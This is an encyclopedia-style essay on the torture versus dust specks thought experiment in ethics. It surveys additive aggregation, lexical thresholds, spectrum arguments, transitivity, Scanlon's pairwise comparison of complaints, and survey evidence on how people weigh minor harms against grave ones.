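# Torture versus dust specks: lexical thresholds and limited aggregation

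## The dust specks case and what it asks

The dust specks case is a thought experiment about whether a great many tiny harms can together be worse than one terrible harm. In one outcome, a single person is tortured for 50 years. In the other, nobody is tortured, but an immense number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Anyone who simply adds up harms has to say that the specks are worse, because there are so many. Many people cannot believe that, and since the 1990s a growing number of philosophers have looked for a principled way to reject it.

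Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, published the case on 30 October 2007 in a blog post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. The speck irritates the eye for a moment, barely enough to notice, and has no distant effects, such as a driver blinking at the wrong time and crashing. Without that stipulation the puzzle would disappear, because among so many people even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal crash would mean more deaths than there have ever been humans. Few would hesitate to prefer one torture to that. Yudkowsky also specified that the torture kills nobody, so that no reader could argue that the victim loses a possibly endless life. He withheld his own answer at first, and later chose the torture.

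### The number and the sum

Yudkowsky set the number of people with specks at 3^^^3, where each ^ stands for an arrow in a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the powers into a tower, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

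The first three levels give the 7.6 trillion just mentioned. The fourth, with trillions of levels still to go, gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

If one second of torture is as bad as a trillion trillion specks, then fifty years of it, about 1.6 billion seconds, is as bad as 1.6 × 10^33 specks. The fourth level of the tower is already far larger than that, and adding a million zeros to the exchange rate would not change the result. In general, if each speck has badness *s* and the torture has badness *T*, then *N* specks are worse once *N* is larger than *T*/*s*. Such an *N* exists for any fixed *s* above zero and any finite *T*. A reader could set *s* at one divided by 3^^^3, or smaller still, but Yudkowsky could then raise *N* by adding a fourth arrow.

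The sum requires only that a speck has some badness, that the torture has a finite badness on the same scale, and that every speck adds the same amount.

Denying that a speck is bad at all doesn't solve the puzzle, because the puzzle also arises with other mild harms. *Intuitions about large number cases* (Pummer 2013) compares two years of excruciating torture with very mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. A hangnail pain is plainly a pain, and many people still think that no number of them would be worse than the torture.

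A more interesting way to avoid this conclusion is to let each further speck add less badness than the one before. If the first adds 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total approaches 2 but never reaches it. If the torture is worse than 2 units, no number of specks can then outweigh it. This works only if the decline is steep enough. If the specks added 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of people. Taking the logarithm of 3^^^3 removes only about one level from a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion levels high, so the specks would still easily outweigh the torture.

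In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, a blog post that defends the additive answer, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) challenges the steep version by asking why the badness of one person's irritated eye should depend on whether strangers in distant galaxies have irritated eyes too. On the halving series, the fortieth speck adds less than two trillionths of the badness that the first one did, though the fortieth eye stings just as much. A defender could say that the shrinking amounts belong to the group and not to any member of it, since nobody is really "the fortieth". But the defender would then have to explain why the same isn't true of torture. If it were, the fortieth torture victim would hardly matter either, which almost nobody is willing to accept.

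### Which outcome is worse, and whom to spare

The disputed step is aggregation, which means combining the harms or claims of different people into a total that can outweigh what is at stake for one person. Full aggregation is the view that enough harms, however small, always outweigh any one large harm.

The case combines the question of which outcome is worse with the question of whom one ought to spare, if one can spare only the torture victim or the people with specks. Yudkowsky's original wording was about which outcome the reader would prefer, while a later summary on his site LessWrong was about what the reader would do if forced to choose between torturing someone and handing out specks. The answers can differ, since a person may accept that the specks are worse in total and still think it wrong to abandon someone to 50 years of torture to prevent them. Someone who thinks we should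 always produce the best outcome will give both questions the same answer, but that is itself a substantial moral view.

Philosophers have challenged the sum in different ways. Some hold that there is a lexical threshold, a level of severity above which a single harm is worse than any number of harms below it. T. M. Scanlon, who tests moral principles by the objections that individuals could raise against them, refuses to add different people's complaints together, so he compares the torture victim's complaint with that of only one person with a speck at a time. Relevance views add up only those claims strong enough to count against the strongest claim on the other side. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, says such limited aggregation aims to reconcile the commitment that numbers matter when the harms are equal or similar with wariness about counting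 heads when a few face grave harm and a great many face a minor one. The threshold reply is about which outcome is worse, while the other two are mainly about whom to spare. Alastair Norcross rejects all such limits and defends addition with a spectrum argument that moves from a severe harm to a trivial one by small steps.

### What people say when asked

These replies all start from the conviction that the specks cannot outweigh the torture, so it matters how widely people share that conviction and whether it deserves trust. Nobody can carry out the case itself, but there are milder versions in health policy. In 1990 a state commission in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and placed tooth capping above surgery for fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged, and the state dropped the ranking.

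In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve (2018) reviewed the surveys on such trade-offs, looking for people who let many substantial harms, but no number of minor harms, outweigh a few deaths or other grave harms. In a 1996 study, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many cures of a lesser condition would equal the benefit of saving ten lives. The lesser condition was either a small cyst on the hand or a benign brain tumour that causes severe headaches. About 36% gave a number for the tumour but said that no number of cysts would be enough, and about 60% gave a number for both. These figures rest on Voorhoeve's assumption that anyone who refused to give a number for the tumour also refused to give one for the cyst.

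In a larger American survey, Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) asked 827 people to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million people of a less severe condition. When that condition was paralysis in one foot, 40% would always cure the quadriplegics, compared with 7% when it was paraplegia. Of those who always chose the quadriplegics, 59% still did so when the number on the other side could rise to everyone in the world. Voorhoeve applied that 59% to both groups and subtracted, which put the share with the mixed pattern at 19.5%. He treats this as a lower bound because a paralysed foot is much worse than a cyst, let alone a speck.

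He was unimpressed by this evidence and later helped produce better evidence. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, surveyed a sample chosen to represent the UK population. They kept the 389 people who ranked three conditions in the intended order of severity: a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder. Respondents advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. They first chose between curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 of a lesser condition. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many cures of the lesser condition would make the two programmes equally worth choosing, or that no number would be enough.

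Against the nail disease, 71% said that no number would be enough. Against paraplegia, 13% did. Taking each person's two answers together, 33% fitted limited aggregation and only 12% fitted full aggregation. Another 12% always put the worst-off first, even against paraplegia. The remaining 44% fitted none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to 100 deaths and 100 cases of paraplegia, or of the nail disease. (The 33% leaves out of the refusals to prioritise people who had rated the two conditions as close in severity; on a stricter count it falls to 25%.)

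These surveys are only indirect evidence about the dust specks case. The respondents weighed death, not torture, and a nail disease is worse than a speck. They were also asked whom to help, and Damschroder and colleagues found people far more likely to say "no number" when asked which group to treat than when asked which group's cure amounts to a greater benefit. So the surveys give more support to the claim that people would spare the torture victim than to the claim that they think the torture is the worse outcome. Some of the 71% may also have been protesting against having to choose at all, though that is hard to believe of the people who refused to trade deaths for nails and then named a number for paraplegia. The surveys do establish that resistance to full aggregation is common outside philosophy departments, though not that it is correct.

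### Birds in oil ponds

The main reason to think it incorrect is that people are bad at feeling the size of large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog makes this objection and points to a well-known finding about birds from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation prices things that have no market by asking people what they would pay for them. Exxon hired the team after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected claims against it to use the method, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company put no pressure on their work.

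The researchers told people at two shopping malls that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much, at most, their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to cover the ponds. Each person saw one of three randomly assigned versions.

| Birds saved per year | Share of the region's birds, as stated | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
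|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

People were willing to pay almost the same amount to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. This is scope neglect, in which the size of a problem barely affects how people respond to it. Their response to 3^^^3 dust specks therefore probably doesn't reflect the size of that number either.

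The study is weaker evidence for that conclusion than its fame suggests. Each respondent saw only one of the three numbers, so nobody compared them. The questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of the 8.5 million in the region, and respondents who went by that share would have seen a tiny figure in every version. How much people offer to pay also depends on what their household can spare, not only on how bad they judge the outcome to be.

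Defenders of the specks verdict can also cite the surveys. If people were simply numb to large numbers, they would have refused to trade deaths for paraplegia about as often as they refused to trade them for nails, but they did not. Voorhoeve points out that numbness could explain this pattern only if the felt importance of helping more people levelled off at a ceiling, and the ceiling was lower for minor harms than for serious ones. This is the halving series applied to how people feel rather than to how bad things are. If the explanation were true, it would discredit the verdict, since helping the hundred-and-first person matters as much as helping the third. But the research he cites suggests that an untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm has no ceiling. He concludes that the explanation is worth testing but so far lacks evidence.

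That reply works better for the surveys than for the specks. A health system has millions of patients, and people have at least a rough idea of what a million is, but nobody has any idea of 3^^^3. Few readers of Yudkowsky's case would probably answer differently if the number were a billion. The verdict can therefore stand only if it doesn't depend on imagining how many people are involved.

Pummer's opponents, whom he calls "Large Number Sceptics", hold that weighing the hangnails against the torture would require an intuitive grasp of billions of years' worth of hangnail pain, which nobody has. Pummer replies that the verdict has decent intuitive support that doesn't depend on such a grasp. Smaller numbers illustrate how this could be true. A thousand hangnails spread over a thousand people seem nowhere near as bad as two years of torture, and adding another thousand does not seem to bring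 them any nearer. That looks like a judgement about the kind of harm, and it involves only numbers people can handle. The sceptic will reply that scope neglect would produce the same impression, and it is hard to see how introspection could settle which of them is right.

Paul Gowder argued that utilitarianism rests on intuition just as the preference for the specks does, a point Yudkowsky takes up in a follow-up post, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. People find it obvious that two equal harms are twice as bad as one because they have small cases in mind, and extending that intuition to 3^^^3 people takes it as far beyond experience as the rival verdict. Scope neglect is a reason to be less sure that the torture is worse, but not to be sure that the specks are worse. To support that conclusion, a defender of adding up harms needs an argument that doesn't depend on imagining so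 many people.

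## One death against many headaches: Norcross's sequence and lexical thresholds

Norcross (1997) supplied such an argument in *Comparing Harms*, ten years before Yudkowsky's post. He imagined a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches, which will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. He was writing for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Many of them would like to say that no number of headaches could justify the death. To say so, they need a claim Norcross calls Less, which states that any number of people having minor headaches is less bad than one innocent person's early death.

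Norcross compares Less with a much stronger claim, Less′, on which anything worse than a minor headache is worse than any number of minor headaches. If Less′ were true, one mildly sprained ankle would be worse than minor headaches for billions of people, which hardly anyone could believe. So enough headaches can outweigh a mild sprain. Enough mild sprains can likewise outweigh a broken ankle. Norcross sees no point at which this stops, so enough broken ankles can outweigh something worse, and so on until enough severe mutilations outweigh a death.

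Norcross's sequence starts with one death, which is less bad than a certain number of mutilations. Those are less bad than a larger number of slightly milder injuries, and the sequence continues through broken and sprained ankles to an enormous number of mild headaches. Transitivity is the principle that when one outcome is worse than another, it is also worse than anything that the other is worse than. Applying it to the whole sequence, Norcross concludes that the headaches are worse than the death, and that Less is false.

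Nobody has to imagine the final number in a spectrum argument like this one, because each judgement compares only two neighbouring harms.

Bentham's Bulldog constructs a spectrum of water temperatures, in Fahrenheit. One person boiling in 200-degree water is surely less bad than 100 people boiling at 199.99 degrees, which is less bad than 10,000 people at 199.98. Somewhere above 100 degrees, the temperature of a warm bath, the water becomes no more than mildly uncomfortable. Going down to 100 takes 10,000 steps, and multiplying the victims by 100 at each step gives 10^20,000 people. That number has about 20,000 digits, far fewer than even the fourth level of the tower that makes up 3^^^3. Even if each step multiplied the victims by a number 360 million digits long, the total would still fall short of 3^^^3.

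Anyone who thinks the torture is worse than the specks therefore has to deny one of the steps or deny transitivity.

### Two years of torture against a hangnail

Larry Temkin denied transitivity in 1996, using an example he adapted from Stuart Rachels. As Norcross sets it out, it rests on three claims:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long.
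2. Unpleasant experiences range by small steps from torture down to a hangnail.
3. A hangnail for one's whole life, however long that life is, is better than two years of excruciating torture.

The argument compares 25 very long lives, A to Y, all worth living. Life A contains two years of torture, B four years of slightly milder torture, C eight years of something milder still, and so on to Y, which contains more than 32 million years of a mild hangnail. By claim 1, each life is worse than the one before it. If "worse than" is transitive, Y must be worse than A, but by claim 3 it isn't, so Temkin rejects transitivity.

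Norcross gives up claim 3. Two years is a large part of an ordinary life, but in a life of 32 million years it is equivalent to 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, or ten seconds every five years. Temkin had replied that the spectrum might need far fewer steps, since twelve small steps of colour lead from red to violet, and twelve doublings would give a hangnail lasting only 8,192 years. Norcross points out that yellow isn't better or worse than yellowish green, so colours can't show how small a step in pain must be before twice as much of the milder pain is worse.

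He also describes a life without torture but with tasteless food, a tedious job, contemptuous colleagues, a draughty room and a permanent hangnail. With enough such details the life stops being worth living, which makes it worse than A, a life worth living despite the torture. This shows at most that minor miseries together with the loss of most good things can outweigh torture. Temkin could still deny that hangnails alone can outweigh it.

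Giving up transitivity wouldn't remove the puzzle, because it also arises when we compare each life directly with A. Life B is worse than A, and by claim 3 life Y isn't. So somewhere in the sequence from B to Y, a life that is worse than A is followed by one that isn't, though their pains differ only slightly in intensity. Bentham's Bulldog credits Theron Pummer with the same point about numbers of people: at some level of pain enough victims would outweigh the torture, and at a slightly lower level no number would.

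Norcross adds that if A is worse than any amount of hangnail pain, some life in the sequence must be the first that is not. He finds it hard to see how that life could be worse than the one before it, as claim 1 requires. Someone who has given up transitivity could object that ruling this out comes very close to assuming transitivity.

People who reject transitivity also have to accept circular rankings. Norcross describes a driver who can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, where it will cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs and the death worse than the headaches, then whatever the driver chooses, another choice would have been better. Bentham's Bulldog adds the familiar money pump, in which a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap and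 end up with the original item, three pennies poorer. Since rejecting transitivity still leaves a sudden break between neighbours in the sequence, it seems better to keep transitivity and deny one of the steps.

### Thresholds and weaker breaks

A lexical threshold denies a step in Norcross's sequence, because no number of harms below the threshold can outweigh one above it. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters are the same. In the version that Smith (2025) develops in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, each outcome has more than one score. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1), then *N* headaches score (0, −*N*). The first numbers determine the ranking, and the second numbers only break ties. The death is therefore worse for every *N*, and the ranking is transitive.

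Using two scores ranks a drug with a one in a hundred million chance of killing a patient as better than one with a 20% chance. If we instead called a death infinitely bad, the riskier drug would be no worse, as Smith explains, because any fraction of infinity is still infinity.

The difficulty is where to put the threshold. In the water example, there would have to be some temperature, say 150 degrees, at which one person's suffering is worse than that of any number of people in water a hundredth of a degree cooler. Basing the threshold on duration instead of intensity doesn't help much. Bentham's Bulldog asks us to keep the temperature fixed and shorten a ten-minute pain by one second while giving it to 100,000 times as many people. That also seems to make things worse, and so does each repetition of the step.

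In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that the break need not be so abrupt. They wrote about goods, but Vinding (2020) restates their central result for harms in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*. One harm is strongly worse than another if a single case of it is worse than any number of cases of the other. It is weakly worse if some number of cases of it, perhaps a large number, is worse than any number of cases of the other.

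Suppose single cases of three harms have a badness of 5, 3 and 2, and each further case of the same harm adds half as much as the one before. Cases of the middle harm can then add up to almost 6, so enough of them outweigh one case of the worst harm. Cases of the mildest harm can add up to almost 4, so enough of them outweigh one case of the middle harm, but no number of them outweighs one case of the worst.

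A weak break is harder to avoid. Suppose some number of tortures is worse than any number of specks. Either torture is weakly worse than the next harm down, or some number of cases of that next harm is at least as bad as those tortures, and therefore also worse than any number of specks. In the second case, the same two possibilities arise one step further down. If no break has occurred before the last harm above the specks, then that harm is weakly worse than a speck. The proof assumes transitivity and that any two outcomes are comparable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed with each other about how to interpret it. One interpretation is that small steps never lead to a radical difference, so the supposed threshold is an illusion. The other is that a harm can be only slightly worse than its neighbour and still be weakly worse in this technical sense.

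Vinding's illustrations make the second reading easier to accept. Perhaps one second of torment is no worse than a great many stubbed toes, but three seconds are worse than any number of them. No single step from a stubbed toe to one second of torment, then to two and then to three, has to cross an unbridgeable gap.

Keeping the gentler threshold means giving up Independence, the principle that if one thing is at least as bad as another, swapping the first in for the second within any larger whole leaves that whole at least as bad. Cato (2026) proved in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that, given this principle and the assumptions of the previous proof, the weak break becomes an abrupt one. If *k* scalds are at least as bad as one torture, we can replace the tortures in a group of *m* one at a time, each with *k* scalds. No replacement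 makes things less bad, so *mk* scalds are at least as bad as *m* tortures. Therefore, if some number of tortures is worse than every number of scalds, a single torture already is. To avoid this result, a defender of the gentler threshold must say that how much a harm adds depends on which other harms there are. Bentham's Bulldog objected to the same odd dependence, on strangers in distant galaxies, in the case of the halving series.

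### Where to put the threshold

An abrupt break would be less troubling if something important happened at it, and Dorsey (2009) argues in *Headaches, Lives and Value* that something does. Schönherr (2018) explains the proposal in *Still Lives for Headaches*. A death or a permanent migraine wrecks the projects around which a person has built a life, such as becoming a philosopher, and a mild headache doesn't. On this view, any harm that wrecks such a project is worse than any number of harms that don't. One advantage over putting the threshold at death itself is that this view doesn't imply that an extra minute of life is worth more than getting to see the Northern Lights.

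Schönherr's counterexample is Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but takes up the flute, his second choice, because the noise of the trombone gives him terrible headaches. On Dorsey's view, Bob's loss of his project is worse than everybody on Earth having headaches not quite bad enough to disrupt their plans, which is very hard to believe. Dorsey could raise the threshold and count only the loss of every possible project. But then one person losing every project would be worse than billions of people losing all but one of theirs. Projects also matter to people in different degrees, so they form a new spectrum from the most cherished to the least.

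John Broome found a gap in the spectrum argument as Dorsey had stated it. Dorsey's premise was that for every harm, enough cases of some milder harm outweigh it. Broome pointed out that an endless chain of worse and worse events can level off below some harm and never reach it. A chain of milder and milder harms starting from death could likewise level off before reaching headaches. Schönherr accepts this as a formal correction and answers with a finite chain, in which serious migraines seven days a week give way to migraines on six days, then five, and eventually to one barely noticeable headache lasting a minute. The water example avoids the problem in the same way, because its 10,000 equal steps reach the bottom.

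A defender might also say that the threshold is vague. Just as removing no particular grain turns a heap of sand into something less than a heap, perhaps no particular hundredth of a degree marks the end of agony. The defender then wouldn't have to say that the break falls between any two particular temperatures. This makes the threshold less arbitrary but hardly less steep, because somewhere in the vague range, harms that no number of milder ones can outweigh still give way to harms that enough milder ones can outweigh. Schönherr's examples also involve no borderline cases. Bob has definitely lost his project, and it may be just as clear that a million people with serious migraines for a month have kept theirs, yet the migraines still seem worse.

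### Small chances of terrible harm

Michael Huemer argued in 2010, and again on his blog Fake Nous, that lexical priority fails once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a death always outranks lesser considerations. If even the smallest chance of a death also outranks them, Huemer says, nobody may go near anybody else, because there is always some chance of passing on a fatal disease. If only a certain death outranks them, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

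A probability cut-off short of certainty causes problems when risks add up. Suppose courts may punish only people who are at least 95% likely to be guilty, and two defendants are each 96% likely to be, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. If the 5% limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person applies to both punishments together, a court could punish either defendant but not both.

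Huemer's charge of paralysis is fair against an absolute prohibition, but someone who ranks outcomes can answer it. Every option, even staying at home, carries some risk of death, and one can always choose the option with the lowest risk. But small harms then hardly ever matter. Smith gives the example of a short drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers. If the drive even slightly raises the chance of killing someone, no number of headaches could justify it.

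Bentham's Bulldog adapts Huemer's argument to defend the claim that enough dust specks are worse than one torture. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems clearly better than a one-in-*N* chance of preventing one torture, where *N* is larger than any number you can think of. Now suppose *N* galaxies each face the same choice. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, whatever happens in the others, it is better to spare them in all the galaxies at once. But the chances given up would together have prevented one torture on average. Some number of stubbed toes is therefore worse than one torture, and the same reasoning works for specks.

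Smith responds to the problem of risk by letting people ignore risks that are small enough. Probability alone can't define "small enough", because any risk can be split into smaller ones. The risk of a fatal crash, for example, can be divided by where the crash might happen, finely enough that each part falls below the cut-off. Smith therefore judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be. However finely one divides an outcome, at least one part is as normal as the whole, so redescribing a serious risk can't make every part of it negligible. But a rare fatal reaction to a drug looks just as abnormal when a billion people take the drug, and ignoring the risk would then be a mistake, because somebody will almost certainly die.

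The best reply seems to be to reject the move from one galaxy to all of them. It is consistent to say that a driver can reasonably ignore the risk of a single trip but a government planning a billion trips can't. The defender then has to admit that the right choice here may depend on how many similar choices there are elsewhere. This is a new drawback for a defender of a sharp threshold, but anyone who has given up Independence to avoid an abrupt break has already accepted something very similar.

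### Small losses and large gains

Thresholds have another drawback, which is hard to see in the dust specks case because the people with specks have so little at stake. Suppose a great many people could gain a lot if one very badly off person lost a little. Most people would allow that. Sakamoto (2025) proved in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* that if a transitive ranking counts an outcome as better whenever it is better for everyone, it cannot both allow such sacrifices in general and protect the badly off from the trivial interests of the many.

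To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose that a gain of 10 for a very badly off person outweighs a loss of 1 for each of any number of well-off people. Suppose also that a gain of 2 for each of 100 people outweighs a loss of 1 for one person. The example starts with three badly off people and 3,300 well-off ones.

| Stage | Each badly off person | Each well-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Help the three badly off in turn, each time at a cost of 1 to everyone well off | +10 | −3 |
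| Take 1 from each of the three, eleven times over, each time giving 2 to a fresh group of 100 | −11 | +2 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

Each step counts as an improvement under one of the two principles, yet everyone ends up worse off than at the start. A threshold view avoids this result by rejecting the second principle. But it then implies that even a very small loss to someone below the threshold can outweigh large gains to any number of people above it.

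Sakamoto found that a compromise is possible if the ranking of outcomes depends on the share of the population that gains rather than the number of people. His example combines average well-being with a special penalty for everyone below a poverty line. But duplicating each population can then change how two outcomes are ranked. Given some standard assumptions, a ranking that is unaffected by duplication and protects everyone from trivial interests without a poverty line must give absolute priority to the worst off, however little they gain and however much others lose.

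### The verdict on the specks

On a sharp lexical threshold, 50 years of torture scores (−1, 0) and the specks score (0, −3^^^3). The torture is worse, and adding more arrows to 3^^^3 changes only the second number. The gentler version gives the same answer as long as the torture is worse than the ceiling the specks can never pass. The two versions may disagree if the torture is much shorter. With a sharp threshold of intensity, one second of torture would still be worse than all the specks. Vinding takes from the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld the view that extreme suffering must last for some time before it outranks everything milder. On that view, one second of torture might be the lesser evil.

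## One injured worker against many viewers: Scanlon's refusal to add up complaints

A lexical threshold makes the torture the worse outcome. T. M. Scanlon resists addition without ranking outcomes, by asking what we can justify to each person. In his best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, with one arm pinned under fallen equipment. His hand is crushed, and he keeps getting agonising electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a great many people are watching a World Cup match that won't be over for an hour. Waiting will not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones now, however many people are watching.

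In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post that quotes the case, Bertram (2006) could imagine some members of the Harvard philosophy department rescuing the worker at once, but he thought the case failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. An hour of shocks is much less severe than 50 years of torture, though, so even a reader who would let the match finish can agree with Scanlon about the specks.

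### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. An objection to a principle counts only if an individual has it on their own behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a reasonable person withdraws an objection on seeing that every alternative would burden somebody else more. A viewer can object to a principle that interrupts the football, but Jones has a far stronger objection to a principle that leaves him there. This is true even with a million viewers, because each has only the same weak objection and none can object on behalf of them all.

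Philosophers call this method pairwise comparison. John Taurek had already described it, in a passage that *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) quotes, as the natural way to think about one person in great pain and many in lesser pain. On his view, we compare the one person's pain with that of any individual in the group, and adding up the group's separate pains does not seem natural.

In the dust specks case, the torture victim objects to 50 years of agony and each of the others objects to a moment's irritation. The victim's objection is far stronger than any other person's, so we should spare the victim. This reasoning doesn't depend on the number 3^^^3, and Scanlon could even grant that the specks are worse in total.

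Pairwise comparison also handles Norcross's sequence without a threshold. If we must choose between sparing one person from water at 200 degrees and sparing 100 people from water at 199.99, the one person has the strongest complaint, so we should help that person. The same goes for every later step. There is no arbitrary break because the number of people never matters. But most people would want to help the hundred.

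### Two lives or one

The problem with pairwise comparison is most obvious when the harms are equal. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either A, alone on one rock, or B and C, together on another, before the tide drowns them. Each has an equally strong objection to dying, so pairwise comparison gives us no reason to save two people instead of one. Taurek accepted this and said he would flip a coin, though Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek never said anyone was required to.

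Scanlon tried to justify saving two people rather than one without adding up their complaints. If only A and B were in danger, their complaints would balance and we could save either. If C is in danger alongside B, and we may still decide exactly as we would have done without him, C can complain on his own behalf that we are not giving his life the same moral significance as the others'. Scanlon says we should answer this complaint by letting C's presence break the tie. Frances Kamm had given a similar argument before him.

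Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that this lets claims combine after all. C's claim can decide the matter only because B's claim already offsets A's. Without B, C would have no better claim than A. C's claim therefore favours the larger group only together with B's, which amounts to the claim of a group.

*Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) contains a possible reply. Adding up complaints to decide which principle is justified would violate Scanlon's rule. But individuals might each have their own reasons to want a principle that tells rescuers to count, and choosing it for those reasons would not violate the rule. Zhang nevertheless thinks that Scanlon's own argument fails. A weighted lottery that gave B and C a two-in-three chance of rescue, and A a one-in-three chance, would also let C make a difference. And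 C's complaint would be no stronger if a billion people shared his rock, although the case for saving them would surely be stronger.

Muñoz doubts that treating people as equals requires letting C break the tie. A voting rule that gives everybody a veto treats all voters alike, yet when voters disagree, one person changing sides usually doesn't change the result. Taurek's view works the same way. Scanlon must therefore also assume that an extra person should break a tie, which is close to what Taurek denied.

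Tie-breaking also doesn't help a large group whose harms are slightly less serious, such as a thousand people facing paraplegia when one person faces death. Scanlon suggested that some lesser harms are serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, and others later developed this suggestion into relevance views. He wrote in 2002 that he had found the part of his book on aggregation the least satisfactory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) concedes that his formulation of contractualism has "some serious problems", though he doesn't regret offering it.

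Derek Parfit proposed dropping the individualist restriction, the rule that only single individuals' reasons count. People could then object that a principle burdens many others like them, which would make it easy to justify saving two lives instead of one. Parfit thought the utilitarians' mistake was to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed, and that giving extra weight to the worse off would correct it. But even with that extra weight, 3^^^3 specks would outweigh the torture. Dropping the restriction would also remove what Scanlon saw as the clear difference between contractualism and utilitarianism. Parfit himself argued that the revised theory amounts to rule consequentialism, which chooses moral rules by their consequences.

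### The separateness of persons

The motive for the restriction goes back to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by treating a loss to one person and a gain to another as though both fell within a single life. On the standard interpretation, the problem is that someone who suffers for another person's benefit isn't compensated, as they would be if they suffered now for a greater benefit to themselves later. An online article on the *separateness of persons* illustrates this interpretation with a passage from Robert Nozick.

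The torture victim gets no compensation for sparing other people the specks, but those people would get none for sparing the victim either. The lack of compensation therefore can't be why we should spare the victim. If we should, the reason must be how much worse torture is than a speck.

Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that it is those who reject aggregation who fail to respect the separateness of persons. He imagines Amy, who has a separate desire for each person to flourish, and Jim, whose only desire is that the worst-off position be as good as possible. If five people die instead of one, five of Amy's desires go unsatisfied. Jim stops caring about anyone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody who is worse off. Chappell thinks Scanlon's tie-breaker is a step towards Amy's view but doesn't go far enough, because we are not valuing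 B and C separately if B's presence makes it any less important to save C.

This is a serious objection to pure pairwise comparison, but a weaker argument that specks can outweigh torture. Under the two-score ranking described earlier, every speck makes the outcome worse, whatever happens to anyone else, yet no number of specks outweighs the torture. Someone who ranked outcomes this way would care about each person separately, as Amy does, but deny that all their harms belong on one scale. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, seems right that the separateness of persons raises the question of aggregation without settling it.

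### Deaths on the road

Norcross's second argument is about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year and inconvenience a great many drivers somewhat, but hardly anyone thinks the country is morally obliged to impose it. Some readers reply that he has convinced them it is, but he can then ask them about 40 miles per hour, or 30, or about abolishing private cars. Norcross asks why, if we may accept deaths for the sake of convenience, we may never kill one person to cure any number of headaches. He considers eight possible differences between the cases and finds none of them sufficient.

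Two concern who the victims are. Nobody can tell which of the dead would have lived under a lower limit, and there may be no fact of the matter. Norcross imagines a governor who decides to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. It makes no moral difference whether he first has them rounded up and their names recorded or drops a hydrogen bomb without learning who they were. In another example, two prisoners are due to die by gas at noon, and a truly random device is about to spare one. An official unplugs it, and both die. Nothing determines which prisoner would have lived, but what the official did is as bad as killing one person.

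Three more concern consent. The victims could vote for the government that sets the limits, they benefit from fast roads, and they chose to risk travelling. But many victims are children, who can't vote and may have no say in whether they travel. Many adults have little choice either, because they can't reach a shop or a doctor except by road. Faster driving also burns more fuel, and the pollution kills some people who never go near a car. As for the benefit to victims, killing someone to cure other people's headaches would seem no better if we cured the victim's own headache first.

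Norcross rejects the suggestion that the cases differ because we can't be certain a higher speed limit will kill anyone. He replies that we would feel no better about the headache case if the victim had to play Russian roulette with a thousand-barrelled revolver that had only one empty chamber.

The remaining two are that setting a speed limit lets people die without killing them, and that nobody intends their deaths. These would help only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die, or if intending one death were worse than foreseeing any number. If killing someone were only a hundred times worse than letting someone die, a hundred times as much convenience could make up for it. Combining the two distinctions doesn't help either. Norcross describes a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth unless Jane shoots and kills Dick, who has wandered into the area its trigger monitors.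 Killing him intentionally can't be worse than letting everybody die, including him.

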